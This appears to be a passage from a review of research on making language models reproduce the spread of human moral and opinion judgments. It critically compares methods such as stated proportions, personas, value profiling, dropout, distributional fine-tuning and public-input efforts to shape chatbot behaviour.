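$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_M(y) - P_H(y)|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. With two options, it equals the absolute difference between the shares the two distributions give to either option.

| Model | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Stated average and spread |
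|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Asking models to state proportions halved GPT-5's error but helped the weaker models less. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and Qwen and GPT-3.5 both did much better when they had to supply just two numbers. Half of the scenarios were new, and the methods ranked similarly on those alone, so the models were not just recalling published ratings.

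The comparison is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because its prompt asked for the model's own rating while the other prompts asked about people. A second test, on 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries, removed this difference by telling the model to answer as a randomly selected participant. With all countries pooled, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with stated proportions, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.55 and 0.24. The survey data came out after both models' training had ended, but their training data may have included material about the survey's four earlier rounds.

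These are large improvements, and the method needs no access to a model's internals. But a distance of 0.27 still means that GPT-5 misplaced over a quarter of the answers. Its estimates of how much people's ratings would vary correlated at 0.53 with the real variation, so they were only a moderate guide to which scenarios divide people. Higher confidence went with more accurate proportions for GPT-5 but less accurate ones for GPT-3.5.

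Asking for proportions also doesn't change the model's own verdicts. A model may correctly estimate that 60% of people would condemn an act and still condemn it in every run. *Sample What You Say* (2026) addresses this by training models to draw answers from a distribution stated in the prompt. Training removed 80–92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds and 61–72% on a task the models had not seen. This makes a model better at sampling from the right proportions, but someone still has to supply them. When the model had to infer the proportions, for example from a respondent's country, training removed 56–69% of the error.

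### Giving the model a persona

Persona prompting is meant to restore the differences between people by having the model imitate a different person in each run. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 500 real respondents from each country. With all countries pooled, the distance fell from 0.55 to 0.37, a smaller improvement than asking for proportions produced. The personas' answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the people they imitated.

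Personas can reproduce differences between groups but tend to lose the disagreement within each group. Suppose a population has ten groups of equal size. In eight of them 60% of people answer yes, and in the other two 45% do, so 57% of the population does. If the model gives every persona its group's majority answer, 80% of the personas will answer yes. More detailed personas help only if the added details predict moral views.

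Personas did not help on the Reddit quarrels in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. Russo and colleagues tried two kinds. The first had an age and sex drawn from those that commenters had reported, and the second had an age, gender and political leaning inferred from the other forums where people commented. The average gap was 0.29 with the first kind and 0.27 with the second, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o mini without a persona.

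### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues had more success with a method that varies the values in the prompt instead of the demographic facts. Dynamic Moral Profiling starts from the 60 values that the researchers had found in people's reasons. It then works as follows:

1. Count how often each value appears in all the human reasons. This gives an overall distribution, $G_0$.
2. Give each topic its own distribution of values, $G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$, so that some values can matter more in one topic than in another.
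3. For a dilemma that $N$ people judged, draw $N$ value profiles from its topic's distribution. Each profile contains a few values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put one profile in each prompt and instruct the model to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.
5. Compare the split in the model's $N$ verdicts with the split in people's.

A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of proportions that add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ controls how close they stay to $G_0$. If a value has an overall share of $g$, its share in a topic has a standard deviation of

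$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{\alpha+1}}$$

Autonomy makes up 5.5% of people's mentions, so its share would typically vary by about 7 percentage points between topics at $\alpha = 10$, the setting the researchers chose, and by about 3 points at $\alpha = 50$.

The average gap fell from 22 points with the council of several models to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. But they built the profiles from comments on the same dilemmas they used for the test. Although the profiles don't contain the verdicts, this overlap could still make the method look better than it is. They also tried five values of $\alpha$, apparently on the same dilemmas, and the gap was much larger at the neighbouring values (13.7 points at $\alpha = 5$ and 11.6 at $\alpha = 20$).

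Another test used 300 additional dilemmas that were not used to build the list of values. On these, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% reduction. This result better indicates how the method would perform on new cases, though only on cases from the same forum.

Two of the results are puzzling. On the most contested dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is about half the gap a faithful sampler would show by chance. The results are also surprisingly sensitive to $\alpha$. Such distributions are usually estimated by treating $\alpha$ as a number of imaginary observations, so choosing 10 or 20 should make little difference once a topic has hundreds of real comments. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

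The method also made the models' reasons more varied. The ten most common values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, still well above the figure for people. Some increase in variety was almost inevitable, because the prompts supplied the values. The effect on verdicts is more interesting. It evidently depends on what kind of moral variation the prompts add, since the same procedure brought no improvement with the six broad concerns of Moral Foundations Theory.

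Because someone asking for advice sees only one reply, Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single answer that covered a range of views. One hundred participants each compared five of these merged answers with ordinary ones. They rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), while ratings of usefulness and clarity did not differ significantly. Participants preferred the merged answer in 51.6% of comparisons. The researchers call this preference significant, but a lead that small could easily arise by chance in 500 comparisons.

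### Adding noise inside the model

Another approach changes the model's computation instead of its prompt. A language model uses attention weights to determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Dropout sets some of these weights to zero at random. Developers normally use it only in training, but in *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) left it on while 32 open-weight models judged Moral Machine dilemmas. They aimed to make the models less overconfident.

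Removing 10% of the weights with dropout brought the nine effects closer to those of the website's users in 24 models, moved them further away in seven and left the distance unchanged in one. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.16. The two best models, both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, improved from 0.70 to 0.55 and from 0.69 to 0.52.

Most of these gains are weak evidence of a closer match to people's preferences, because random choice scores roughly 1.1 and a model that starts at 1.8 can improve just by becoming more random. Qwen 3 1.7B, which had the largest gain, went from 1.81 to 1.30. About two-thirds of the models were still no closer to people than a coin toss would be. The Llama results are better evidence, because those models were already much closer than a coin toss. Noise may have helped them by weakening preferences that matched people's in direction but were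 too strong. It can also weaken a preference too much, and Kwon and colleagues note that dropout sometimes made the match worse for age and species, two of the features on which people's preferences are strongest.

It is also doubtful that dropout made the models less confident about particular dilemmas. Kwon and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, $H(p)$, which is 0 when a model always picks the same case and 1 when it picks each case half the time. They split it into two parts:

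$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{within dilemmas}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{between dilemmas}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing Case 1, and a bar means an average over dilemmas. Suppose a model gives Case 1 a probability of 90% in every dilemma. Its total entropy is 0.47, all of it within dilemmas. If the model instead gives Case 1 a probability of 90% in half the dilemmas and 10% in the rest, the total rises to 1, but the entropy within dilemmas stays at 0.47 because the model is as confident about each dilemma as before.

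The study also found that dropout raised the total and the between-dilemma part but left the within-dilemma part almost unchanged. Kwon and colleagues interpret the between-dilemma part as a sign that the models responded more to the scenario, but random noise that differs from one dilemma to the next would raise it too. Running each dilemma many times with different weights removed would help to separate these explanations, and would show how the model's answers to a single dilemma split.

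### Combining communities, or training on their answers

An earlier method, *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024), uses separate language models to represent different communities and another model to combine their outputs. For a yes-or-no question, the combined probability of a yes is a weighted average of the communities' probabilities. The weights for the American public, for example, could be the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the population.

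Wu and Bodhwani point out that the result depends on how the designers divide people into communities. Suppose one community's model answers yes 80% of the time and another's does so 20% of the time. With equal weights, the combined figure is 50%. If the designers split the first community into two models with identical views and again weight every model equally, the combined figure rises to 60%. Weighting by population avoids this, but no weighting can include the views of a community that has no model.

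The method also assumes that each community model represents its community well. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test, and instead trains a single model on the proportions in which people actually answered. The training minimises

$$-\sum_x\sum_y P_H(y \mid x)\,\ln P_M(y \mid x)$$

which is log loss averaged over the human answers. In one poll, 53.8% of Americans called more education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% gave it a lower priority and 3.9% opposed it. The loss for that question is lowest when the model gives the four options those same probabilities. Training on the majority label would push the first option towards 100%.

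Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, on 70% of the 1,506 poll questions in OpinionQA and tested it on questions it had not seen. He measured how far answers would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match the poll respondents'.

| Method | Mean distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
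| Trained model, questions used in training | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on the ones it was trained on, so it had done more than memorize poll results. It also did nearly as well as setting a separate temperature for each question, which is impractical because it requires knowing the human answers in advance.

Training on one topic nearly always improved the model's match with the American public on the others. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. The eight topics did not include moral dilemmas. The target was the public as a whole, so the results don't show whether the model matched the groups within it.

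The training also made the model worse at multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the options even when one was correct. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the same model on open-ended survey answers from a game show. It then did better on general knowledge, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Training a model to match opinion can therefore affect its other abilities, though the losses may be smaller in larger models.

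Training on survey answers can also narrow the range of a model's answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points but reduced the spread of answers. The most accurate model got 57.9% of answers right and kept only half the human spread, while a model that got 38.4% right kept 73% of it. Fine-tuning still reduced the overall distance between the model's answers and people's answers in every run.

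### Different targets for different uses

Researchers who want to forecast a survey can ask a capable model for the percentage of people who will give each answer. This takes less computation than simulating hundreds of respondents and is usually more accurate, but researchers should still check the estimates against real answers from each group of interest.

An Overton-pluralistic answer, which covers the range of reasonable views, is better for someone seeking advice. Dillion and colleagues suggest that a model could also warn users when people are likely to disagree. This is sensible as long as the model presents any figure it gives as an estimate. The space each argument gets should not depend on its popularity, since a view held by 10% of people may rest on a consideration the others have missed.

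A system that has to act must settle on one answer. A lottery weighted by public opinion would give minorities some influence, but it would treat identical cases differently, which seems hard to justify to whoever loses. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. The methods in this section help only with learning what people believe. Deciding how to act requires a rule for choosing among the answers and someone with the authority to set it.

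### How one developer asked the public

Developers face this second task when they decide how a chatbot should behave by default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking.

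OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement might come from the model's earlier training, which had included data on human preferences, so the result is weaker support for the rules than it seems.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The participants did not vote on the proposals or check whether they reflected what they had meant. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with each other for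 future research.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at those disagreements. It released about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 requests, which the same participants had written or rated. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, which recorded both which side they were on and how strongly they felt. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides and another called for a clear, one-sided stance.

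A shorter version usually keeps four criteria per request, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. For the basic income question, it kept the criterion that a response present both sides and dropped the one that it take a clear stance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

They tested both versions on new replies to 140 of the requests, with 982 people, some of whom had taken part before. When the criteria favoured one reply over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time. The crowd's combined ranking agreed much more often, 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the short one. Removing the conflicting criteria therefore didn't reduce agreement with the combined ranking. But that ranking is an average, so it can't show how well the short version serves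 the people whose criteria were removed.
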